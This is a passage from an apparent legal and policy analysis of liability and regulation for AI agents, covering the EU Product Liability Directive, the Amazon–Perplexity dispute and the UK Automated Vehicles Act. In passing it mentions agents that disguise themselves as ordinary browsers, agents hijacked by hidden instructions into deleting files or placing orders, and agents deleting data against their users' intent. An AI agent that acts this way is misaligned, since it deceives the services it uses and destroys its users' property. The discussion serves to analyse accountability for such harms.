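Liability is also a weak deterrent for small companies. Suppose the ten-person firm has $50,000 in assets and its hacking agent could cause $2 million in damage. Spending $30,000 on isolation and monitoring would cut the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. That would save outsiders an average of $80,000, well above the cost of the precaution. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected saving is 4 percent of $50,000, or $2,000, and it won't buy the protection if it considers only its own finances.

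One remedy is compulsory insurance, as most countries have for cars. An insurer that expects to pay the $2 million has a reason to charge more if the firm skips the precaution. In a 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory insurance for developers of advanced AI, along with punitive damages after smaller accidents to account for disasters too large for anyone to insure. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil still judges existing law inadequate and calls for three changes to make AI companies answerable for their systems.

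Agents are harder to insure than cars because car insurers have decades of accident records, while agents and their uses change within months. Insurance also does not help when nobody can identify the operator, as in the matplotlib case.

### A flaw that the laboratory knew about

Suppose the AI laboratory finds in its tests that its model often interprets "reliable" as "without career gaps", and sells the model without telling anyone. The 1999 Act does not help, because it concerns the parties to a contract. Under the CMA's guidance, the business that uses an agent remains responsible for faults that came from a supplier. AB 316 covers the laboratory, but only by removing one of its defences.

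The applicant's most obvious claim against the laboratory would be negligence. But American courts are reluctant to make a company pay strangers for purely financial losses, and the loss from a missed job is mostly financial. The laboratory could also argue that a software firm and an employer each had the chance to test the product. The best evidence would be the test results in the laboratory's own files, and the applicant might have to sue just to learn that they exist.

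*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published by the legal site Just Security on 2 December, concludes that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, above all for model developers. The recruitment example suggests that developers are the hard case because they are furthest from the victim, with other companies' decisions in between.

Business users could try to recover their losses from the laboratory by contract, but the sums may be too small to pursue. If the flaw costs 10,000 employers $500 each in complaints and repeated searches, they lose $5 million in total, but no employer will sue over $500, and its supplier's terms probably limit the claim anyway. The laboratory might then leave the flaw in place even if it could fix it for $200,000. Customers may switch to another model, which gives the laboratory some reason to act, but they have to hear about the flaw first.

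A contract between a vendor and its business customer does not bind consumers or regulators, Frankfurt Kurnit notes, according to PYMNTS. Plaintiffs can argue that an agent was badly designed, lacked safeguards or came without adequate warnings. Florida's attorney general has made such an argument against OpenAI. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. If it does, plaintiffs can use strict liability, which makes a producer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness.

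### Permission to use another company's site

Even when an agent's acts legally count as its user's, a court may still have to decide whether the agent was allowed to use a website. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent. If a user asks for the cheapest batteries, the agent logs in to the user's Amazon account, compares products and places the order. Amazon complained that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept accessing its site after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity answered that the agent acts for the user and so has the user's permissions.

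In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The users had agreed to the agent's access, but the court found that this was not enough without Amazon's agreement. By June the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to PYMNTS.

Amazon has a helpful precedent in that court. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, which let people manage several social media accounts in one place and had kept accessing Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity can point to a 2022 ruling in which the same court thought that collecting public LinkedIn pages probably did not break the Act, but Amazon accounts require a password.

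Perplexity's argument is stronger than it may look, because the 1999 Act treats the order for batteries as the shopper's act. If the login is also the shopper's act, then the person entering the account is its owner, who has a right to be there. The court instead treated Perplexity as a separate visitor that needed its own permission. The same click can therefore count as the shopper's act in deciding who pays and as Perplexity's act in deciding who entered the site. The law already draws this distinction for people. If you send a friend to a shop with your money and a list, you own what the friend buys, but the shop can still ban the friend.

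The agency in the recruitment example could face the same problem. If its agent logged in to the job board with a recruiter's password and ordered a $300 search, the agency would owe the $300, but the board could still object that it had never allowed automated tools. The board might then allow agents from employers and agencies, which pay it, and ban those of applicants, who don't. Applicants would have to answer messages by hand in a process that keeps the 20 who reply fastest.

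Frankfurt Kurnit raises a similar worry about Amazon. If the March ruling stands, a platform could protect its advertising revenue by shutting out rival agents that its customers want to use. Amazon earns money when shoppers see sponsored products, and an agent looking for cheap batteries doesn't need to see them. Platforms also have legitimate reasons to object. An agent that disguises itself is hard to block when it malfunctions, and an agent hijacked by a malicious web page could place orders in a customer's name.

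European payments law settled a comparable dispute by statute. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must give a licensed company access to a customer's payment account when the customer agrees, and the company must identify itself to the bank each time. The customer's permission is enough because the licence requirement gives the bank some assurance about who is getting access. American retailers have no such duty to let shopping agents in, and nobody licenses those agents.

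## The EU Product Liability Directive of 2024

American courts have yet to settle whether software is a product. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts it as one, and member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

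Under both directives, the manufacturer of a defective product pays for the damage it causes, even if nobody was careless. Someone whose kettle catches fire must prove that the kettle was unsafe and that this caused damage. The new directive extends this to software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. An AI system's provider counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells another firm's agent under its own name. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

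Neither the directive nor the German government's bill to implement it, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), defines software. According to the bill's explanatory notes, the omission is meant to keep the law open to later technology.

### Behaviour that appears after the sale

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. The article doesn't specify whether that ability counts for or against the manufacturer, but an explanatory recital states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Recitals guide courts but don't bind them, so a manufacturer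 could still argue that the public expects some mistakes from an agent that learns.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the cause was software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. For an agent that runs in the cloud, that usually means as long as anyone uses it.

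Gradual drift in an AI system is hard to classify under the AI Act but easier to deal with under the directive. The directive's recitals include machine-learning algorithms in the software for which a manufacturer remains liable, so an injured customer does not need to classify the change or establish when it happened.

The directive protects customers less well when an agent uses outside tools. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. If a customer links another company's file-cleaning tool to an agent and the tool wipes a disk, the agent's maker can argue that the tool was outside its control, which leaves the customer to sue the tool's maker. That argument is weaker if the agent's maker advertised the tool as part of the product. Courts must consider the foreseeable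 effects of other products used with the agent, so an agent that obeys any faulty tool may itself be defective.

### Several companies liable for the same damage

When a software firm builds an agent on an AI laboratory's model, the model is a component of the agent. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the firm and the laboratory are jointly liable, and the customer can collect the full amount from either. The two divide the cost under national law. The laboratory is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the firm's design of the agent or its instructions to the laboratory.

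Most leading agents come from American companies. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor that fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked is liable.

A third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. If someone hides an instruction in a document and an agent follows it by deleting the user's files, the manufacturer owes full compensation, provided that the agent's vulnerability to such instructions made it less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

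### Evidence and presumptions

A customer can rarely find out why an agent did something. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical records in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. These rules don't cover the records of companies outside the lawsuit.

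The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use.

It presumes the causal link once the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

Article 10(4) eases the burden of proof further in technically complex cases. A claimant who still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. This helps most where courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It may change little in Ireland, where a civil claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not. The defendant can rebut every presumption.

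The German government expects disclosure requests in about 1,000 cases a year and estimates that each will take a company 40 minutes of work. That may be enough time to find a kettle's test certificate, but an engineer who has to reconstruct what an agent did over several hours and explain it in plain language will need far longer.

### A claim for deleted family photos

Suppose a software firm sells a personal agent in Germany, built on an AI laboratory's model. A customer subscribes in February 2027. In May 2028 the firm installs an update that switches the agent to a newer model from the same laboratory. In June the customer asks the agent to remove duplicate photos, and it permanently deletes the whole folder, including 14,000 family pictures and some other documents.

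The customer has the instruction, the update notice and an empty folder, which should make the claim plausible. The court orders the firm to disclose the agent's log, the firm's tests of the update and similar complaints. The log shows that the agent treated photos taken on the same day as duplicates.

If the firm withheld the log, the court would presume a defect. If no log existed, the customer could not rely on the AI Act's logging duty, which covers only high-risk systems. But deleting originals when told to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, which is another ground for presuming a defect. If the instruction were vaguer, such as "clear out what I don't need", the malfunction would be less obvious, and the customer might have to rely on the rule for complex cases.

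The firm answers that the agent worked properly when the customer bought it. That defence fails because the firm's update introduced the defect. The firm then argues that nobody could have discovered the flaw, which is also a defence under Article 11. The test depends on whether the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was within the firm's control would have revealed the flaw, not on what the firm knew. The firm would struggle to prove this defence, because agents had been deleting the wrong things since at least 2025, when Amazon's Kiro removed a live production environment.

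The customer's losses come to €5,900, plus the photos that nobody can recover.

| Loss | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist recovery of 11,000 photos | €1,800 | Covered |
| 3,000 photos beyond recovery | No market value | Nothing |
| Travel vouchers whose only copies were in the folder | €700 | Probably covered, as a loss that follows from destroyed data |
| Client files from the customer's part-time business | €3,000 | Not covered |
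| A wrong flight that the agent booked the same day | €400 | Not covered |

The German notes explain the second row. A claimant can recover the cost of restoring data, but data that cannot be restored is compensated only if it had economic value. The notes mention payment for pain and suffering only for injury to body or health. The customer therefore gets no compensation for the worst loss. If the customer had also used the family photos in the business, the €1,800 would not be recoverable either, because the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work.

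That leaves €2,500. The customer had clicked past a warning that listed every file, so the court cuts the award by a fifth, to €2,000, for the customer's own fault. The firm pays all of it. If the court finds that the new model was 70 percent responsible, the firm can recover €1,400 from the laboratory. If the firm is bankrupt, the customer can claim the whole €2,000 from the laboratory instead.

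The 1985 rules would have given the customer much less. The newly covered kinds of damage include the loss of private data, and the old €500 deduction from property claims has gone (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

### Losses outside the directive

The wrong flight is a pure financial loss, meaning money lost without injury, damaged property or destroyed data. The recitals state that such losses, along with privacy breaches and discrimination, do not by themselves create liability under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection of people with the terms of the bank JPMorgan, which make customers bear the losses its agent causes. Shopping and payment agents mostly put money at risk, so the directive covers little of what is likely to go wrong with them.

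Businesses can't claim for their own losses either. If an agent deletes a bakery's order records, the bakery must rely on its contract or on ordinary national law.

The rejected applicant in the recruitment example has lost a chance of a job and perhaps suffered discrimination, but neither counts as damage under Article 6. The claim therefore fails, even though the job board may well be the manufacturer of its ranking agent and the agent badly designed. An applicant who developed a medically recognised illness because of the rejection could in theory claim for that, but would have to link the illness to a filter they never saw. Discrimination law still applies, but without the directive's presumptions.

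The break-ins of summer 2026 also fall largely outside the Directive. Hugging Face is a company, and the Directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons. A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, as OpenAI could argue about its internal research model.

### A rule that needs no technical forecast

The argument for liability is that lawmakers do not have to predict how a product will work. The 1985 directive, like the new one, judged defects by the safety people are entitled to expect, and that test has survived four decades almost unchanged. Lawmakers did have to update the old directive's lists of products and damage, which were unclear about software and left out data. The new directive does not assume that a person watches the agent, that the agent stays the same, that one company controls it or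 that training compute measures its danger.

It also leaves the choice of precautions to the company that knows the product best. Suppose the software firm has 200,000 customers and a faulty update would cost one in every thousand of them €2,500, or €500,000 in total. Trying the update on a small group first would cost €60,000 and prevent 80 percent of the damage. A firm that expects to pay for all the damage has reason to run the trial, which would save it €400,000 in compensation, even if no regulator knows that such trials exist.

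The incentive weakens when losses are too small to sue over, as with the flaw that cost each employer $500. If only a tenth of the injured customers claim, the firm expects to pay €50,000. The trial then saves the firm €40,000, which is less than the trial costs. Consumer groups can bring collective actions in the EU, which would raise the amount the firm expects to pay.

Compensation also comes late. Claimants have three years to sue once they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and a trial follows. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) expects that courts will have to work out when software errors justify compensation. Until they do, manufacturers must guess how much safety the public is entitled to expect from an agent.

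The directive forbids contracts and national laws from capping what a manufacturer owes the victim, but it does little about firms that cannot pay. It doesn't require insurance, and joint liability helps only if another liable company is solvent. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably funded without public money.

Even a solvent company cannot fully compensate the victims of the largest disasters. If an agent caused €5 billion of injuries and the firm behind it had €200 million, victims would receive four cents for each euro of damage. The directive excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, which generally require plant operators to hold insurance or other financial security. No such convention exists for AI. Where a single accident could cost more than the company responsible can pay, the law needs to require precautions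 in advance, and liability can only supplement them.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of what this one leaves out. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove in national courts. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In its announcement, the Commission gave the example of a person who suffers discrimination in recruitment involving AI.

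Obtaining the job board's log would have helped the rejected applicant. But the applicant would still have had to show that some company was at fault, which is difficult when each agent did roughly what the previous one asked.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying in its work programme for that year that it foresaw no agreement among the lawmakers. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

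The European Parliament debated the decision again on 22 October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and not innovation. The 2024 directive already treats an AI system that injures someone much like the charger, so her comparison doesn't show a gap in the law. Her demand that liability also cover testing and development does address one, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act gives Europe a full rulebook. But that act provides for fines on companies and gives victims no right to compensation.

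### Countries that have adopted the directive

Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted laws implementing the directive by late summer 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

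National versions of the directive must give the same level of protection, with a few permitted differences. Finland, for example, will not allow manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps that defence for nearly all products. Finland and Sweden also proposed an easier test for claimants who face technical complexity, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive allows it.

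In a country that misses the deadline, a customer generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Until the country adopts the directive's rules, a family whose AI agent deletes their photos may get nothing there for a loss that a German court would compensate.

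## The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The EU's Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation after a product has harmed them. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies earlier, because it requires government authorisation before a vehicle may drive itself.

Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs a person to monitor it in this way does not count as self-driving and cannot get authorisation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires that a person be able to watch and interrupt a high-risk system.

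The Act sets a safety standard and lets manufacturers choose the technology to meet it. The government must write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads will be safer with them than without them. The careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

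### One company responsible for the driving

A carmaker that wants to sell a car that drives itself on motorways must first get type approval, the ordinary technical check for new models. The Vehicle Certification Agency then assesses whether the car can drive itself safely and legally. The authorisation specifies where and in what conditions it may do so, and whether someone in the car, known in the Act as the user-in-charge, must be able to take over.

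Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, probably the carmaker or the software developer. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and its name is recorded in a public register. It is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. If a later software update makes the car worse, the entity is responsible whether or not the update counts as a substantial modification.

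A robotaxi, which has no user-in-charge, also needs a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey, such as the car getting stuck across a junction. One company may hold both roles. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport promises an integrated scheme for such companies.

Using a vehicle on a road will be an offence if the vehicle has neither a driver nor licensed oversight, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies. Because the offence depends on use rather than sale, it also covers prototypes, which the EU AI Act mostly exempts.

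### Handing control back to a person

When the motorway car approaches roadworks it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, which tells the user-in-charge to take control within a set time. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds, so it must keep driving safely while the person puts down a book and looks up. Anyone who may legally be in charge, including disabled people, must be able to perceive the signal. The car must give a second alert when the time runs out, and deal safely with the situation if the person still does not respond. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the government has raised the idea of a minimum handover time.

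| Moment | Who answers for the way the car drives |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | The authorised entity |
| The car has asked for a handover and the time is still running | The authorised entity |
| The time has run out and nobody has taken over | The user-in-charge, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response |
| The person is driving | The person, unless the offence results from something the car did earlier and the person drove with reasonable care |

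In the first two rows, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. They must still be fit to drive and hold a licence, and they lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions. Under a 2018 law, injured people do not have to prove who was at fault. The vehicle's insurer pays them and can then recover the money from the company responsible.

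### Monitoring, penalties and investigation

The government must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform. It can also demand information from the entity and the operator, and require police forces and councils to report incidents.

A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or earn a penalty charge, with a person driving. The entity then faces one or more sanctions:

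- a compliance notice, which requires action to prevent a repeat;
- a redress notice, which can require compensation for road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance";
- a fine, up to a limit that regulations have still to set;
- a change to the authorisation, or its suspension or withdrawal.

The first three do not apply to the entity if the operator's failure wholly caused the infraction. Officials can suspend the authorisation while they investigate a suspected breach.

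The heaviest penalties for companies are for giving the government false safety information or failing to provide information that it requires. These offences carry up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if the missing facts would have revealed a heightened risk of an accident that then kills or seriously injures someone. A manager who agrees to the concealment is also guilty of the basic offence. In the recruitment example, an AI laboratory that hid a known flaw in its model risked little more than a negligence lawsuit, whereas managers at a carmaker that did the same could go to prison.

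Separate inspectors will investigate incidents, including near misses, to find the cause without assigning blame, as Britain already does for air, rail and marine accidents. They may demand information from anyone and order people not to alter evidence.

### What had started by the end of 2026

Most of this has yet to take effect. The Act bars the government from authorising any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect. Transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that it would be asked to approve the statement in 2027. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the Act's remaining provisions.

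In the meantime, companies can apply to run pilots without a safety driver. They must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Remote staff may send guidance to the vehicle but not drive it. The operator must notify officials of safety incidents, such as collisions, within 24 hours of learning of them and send a report within 30 days.

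A pilot that carries passengers also needs a permit, under a part of the Act in force since 15 May 2026. In London, the government can grant one only if Transport for London, the city's transport authority, consents. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that they had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel and is legally responsible throughout. No company had then completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay on technical problems and disputes inside Transport for London and City Hall.

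The Act's design therefore has no record of results yet, and any case for copying it rests on its text.

### Turning the standard into a test

The "careful and competent" standard sets no numerical target for engineers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's June consultation paper, proposes ten principles based mostly on how a good driver behaves. Under these, a vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and take particular care around people most at risk, such as cyclists. Government testing agencies have already adapted driving examiners' framework, and assessors are to apply it to pilot schemes first.

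Officials considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, but rejected it for now because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and problems at some police forces have made local records unreliable. Above all, officials would learn whether a vehicle had met the target only after it had been on the road.

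The approach assumes that vehicles which behave like good drivers will be as safe as good drivers. That is reasonable for people, since someone who handles a difficult junction well can probably also recognise a child in fancy dress. A machine might handle the junction well but fail to recognise the child. The paper accepts that self-driving vehicles may bring different risks, and the yearly monitoring is meant to find out whether they do.

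### How far a fleet must drive

About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year, and vehicles travel roughly 330 billion miles. That is about one death every 200 million miles.

If a self-driving fleet has the same death rate as the average driver, r = 5 deaths per billion miles, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when r × n reaches 3. The fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (5 per billion), or 600 million, miles without a death before officials could be 95 percent confident that it was at least as safe as the average driver. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 12 years to drive that far. Even if the taxis were twice as safe as human drivers, they would have only a 22 percent chance of doing so without a death.

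A fleet can show a reduction in more common kinds of harm over a shorter distance. The table uses rounded annual British figures of 29,500 people killed or seriously injured and 128,000 casualties of all kinds. The last two columns assume a fleet that actually causes 20 percent less harm than human drivers. To show this, it must drive far enough that human drivers would have caused about 70 casualties over the same distance, compared with its 56.

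| Harm counted | Rate per billion miles | Miles with none, to match human drivers | Miles to show 20% less harm | Time for 1,000 taxis to show 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 | 600 million | 14 billion | 280 years |
| Deaths and serious injuries | 90 | 33 million | 780 million | 16 years |
| All reported casualties | 390 | 8 million | 180 million | Under 4 years |

These distances are on the low side. One crash can injure several people, so the figures are less certain than the formula implies. The rates also describe average drivers, and if careful and competent drivers cause half as many deaths, the distances for deaths double. Over 12 years of monthly software updates, the taxis would run 144 versions, and most of the evidence would concern versions no longer in use.

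The longest record the consultation paper cites comes from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence about serious injuries but almost none about deaths, because at the British rate human drivers would have caused only 0.28 deaths over the same distance. The paper also cites a study of insurance claims, which are more frequent than serious-injury crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers.

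Regulators therefore have to use injuries, claims and observed behaviour as proxies for deaths. A proxy can mislead if its causes differ from those of deaths. For example, a car that brakes early may have very few minor bumps and still fail to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road. Where the data come from also matters. Members of the London Assembly Transport Committee were unconvinced that results from American cities would hold on London's roads (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026). The tenth draft principle deals with this by requiring comparisons with British drivers in similar places and conditions.

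### What carries over to software agents

The handover rule would transfer well. If the recruitment agent were unsure about 40 of its 295 rejections, it could send those to the HR officer, allow a day for a reply and hold the letters until one came. The officer would be responsible for those 40, and the software firm for the 255 letters the agent sent by itself. An employer could no longer satisfy the law by naming an overseer who has no time to review decisions. But the rule works only if the agent can identify the cases it can't handle.

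No-blame inspectors would also help. None of the three recruitment companies can demand the others' logs, but an inspector with the Act's powers could obtain all three sets and order the job board to preserve its six-month filter as evidence. After the 2026 break-ins, an inspector could have collected the records directly, so the public would have depended less on accounts from the organisations that ran the tests.

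Naming one responsible entity is harder for agents than for cars, because customers change agents much more than drivers change cars. The Act extends the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software. Adding tools to an agent, however, is normal use, and a software firm could fairly object to answering for a video-scoring service that a customer had added and the firm had never seen. Naming one entity would work if the firm fixed the list of tools, as a carmaker fixes a car's sensors.

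Even then, each of the three agents would have its own entity. When two authorised cars collide, investigators can check each car's driving against the Highway Code. No such code covers how a recruitment agency's agent should interpret the word "reliable", so each of the three entities could show that its own agent had worked properly.

Recruitment also lacks a human benchmark. Britain has driving tests and decades of casualty records, but there is no agreed measure of a right choice in hiring, which also makes Article 15's accuracy figure hard to declare. Harm on the roads is obvious but rare, whereas an agent makes hundreds of decisions a day. Evidence about the agent therefore builds up fast, but only about simple errors. If none of the 295 letters goes to the wrong person, for example, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the rate of such errors is below about 1 percent.

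Finally, authorisation rules are easier to enforce against cars than against AI agents. Police can stop and seize an unauthorised driverless car, but an agent may run on a server abroad and reach a British company through an ordinary web request. A regulator could still require authorisation for agents in work where it already licenses people and can refuse access, such as moving customers' money. The authorisation would have to specify which tasks the agent may do, as a car's specifies which roads it may use. A general office assistant that ranks job applicants and pays invoices would need separate tests for each task.

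## Outcome-based drafting compared with prescriptive rules

The Automated Vehicles Act sets how safely a car must drive and lets the carmaker decide how to achieve that. Lawyers call such rules outcome-based or performance-based. American governments have favoured them since the late 1970s because they let companies find cheaper ways to comply. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that the case for these rules is largely theoretical, and that they can fail when nobody can define, measure or monitor the result well. Hiring has this problem, since nobody can show which five of the 300 applicants were the best.

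### Four kinds of rule

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, compared safety rules for industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. The Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules into four kinds, based on whether they require an action or a result and whether they address one cause of harm or the harm as a whole.

| Kind of rule | Example from industry | Version for the recruitment agent | Usual weakness |
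|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes a method | Install a particular type of valve | A person must open each CV before the agent rejects anyone | Companies cannot switch to a better method |
| Requires a plan | Analyse the risks and run a safety programme | Write down how you will find and correct unfair rejections, then do it | Regulators need experts to judge the plan |
| Fixes a result | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit | Shortlist people with career gaps at 90 percent or more of the rate for others | Regulators may struggle to measure the result |
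| Makes someone pay afterwards | Pay for oil spills | Compensate applicants whom the agent wrongly rejects | Payment comes late, and the company may have no money |

Under a plan rule, a company that writes a good plan and follows it has complied even if it then has an accident. Regulators often call these rules performance-based, which is misleading. Much of the law on advanced AI models consists of plan rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice lets model providers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate, as long as they justify the choice.

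Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that requiring companies to plan how they will control their own risks suits industries in which companies differ widely and inspectors cannot easily measure results. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the idea to AI, which they argue is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers like those on roads. They prefer rules that work like a leash, which allows movement as long as a person keeps hold of it. Each company would study the risks of its own system, then write and follow a plan to control them. The plans would do little to restrain companies unless inspectors read and understood them.

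Outcome-based rules have their own dangers, as Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) explains. They can provoke as many lawsuits as other rules. Companies may cheat, or pass the test in a way that defeats its purpose. Regulators can also concentrate on one goal and neglect the others. When American regulators first required child-resistant medicine bottles, many adults could not open them either, and some left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. A recruitment rule that mentioned only career gaps could fail similarly if the software firm met it by shortlisting fewer older applicants.

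### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's old building rules specified which materials and methods builders had to use. The Building Act 1991 and a code in force from January 1993 instead set required outcomes, such as protecting people's health and safety. Builders could follow officially approved methods or propose an "alternative solution" supported by tests, comparisons or expert advice. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was cheaper and more inventive building. The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve buildings. Councils had to accept private certificates, and the Act did not specify any inspections during construction.

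Mediterranean-style houses became popular from the mid-1990s. They had no eaves, and builders often fixed the smooth outer walls straight onto a timber frame with no gap for water to drain. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. Wind drove rain into the joints, the water could not get out, and the frames rotted.

The people who approved these houses could not judge whether the walls would keep water out. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) draws on two official inquiries, which found that the code gave little detail on moisture from outside, that no approved method covered weathertightness, and that many certifiers were poorly trained. Developers could build where the council was lenient or hire a private certifier instead, so approval standards fell.

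In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes had failed, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. Many builders had gone out of business by then. Councils were jointly liable and could raise local taxes, so owners sued them. The government eventually offered to pay a quarter of approved repair costs if the council paid another quarter, which moved much of the loss to taxpayers.

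It is less clear how much the switch to outcome-based rules contributed to this. Similar walls also failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Vancouver stopped builders from using the method until Canada had updated its code. May concludes that New Zealand would probably have had the problem under its old rules too, but would have dealt with it before it became a crisis.

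Layton argues that the reform may have paid for itself. Layton converts the repair bill to 1991 prices, discounts later repairs at 8 percent a year and removes failures that would have happened anyway, which reduces the bill to about NZ$1.4 billion. New Zealand put up NZ$77 billion of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so on these figures a productivity gain of about 1.8 percent would have covered the loss. But Layton discounts the repairs and not the value of the buildings. Discounting both in the same way raises the necessary gain to roughly 3.5 percent, assuming a steady pace of construction, and this figure still leaves out the harm to residents' health.

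New Zealand kept its result-based building code but in 2004 replaced the system around it with a more conservative one, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. Anyone who approves buildings there now needs accreditation. Lawmakers who set required results for AI agents must likewise make sure that someone can judge, at the time of approval, whether an agent meets them, because a recruitment agent, like a building, can have defects that are hard to see when it is approved.

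### Volkswagen's emissions tests

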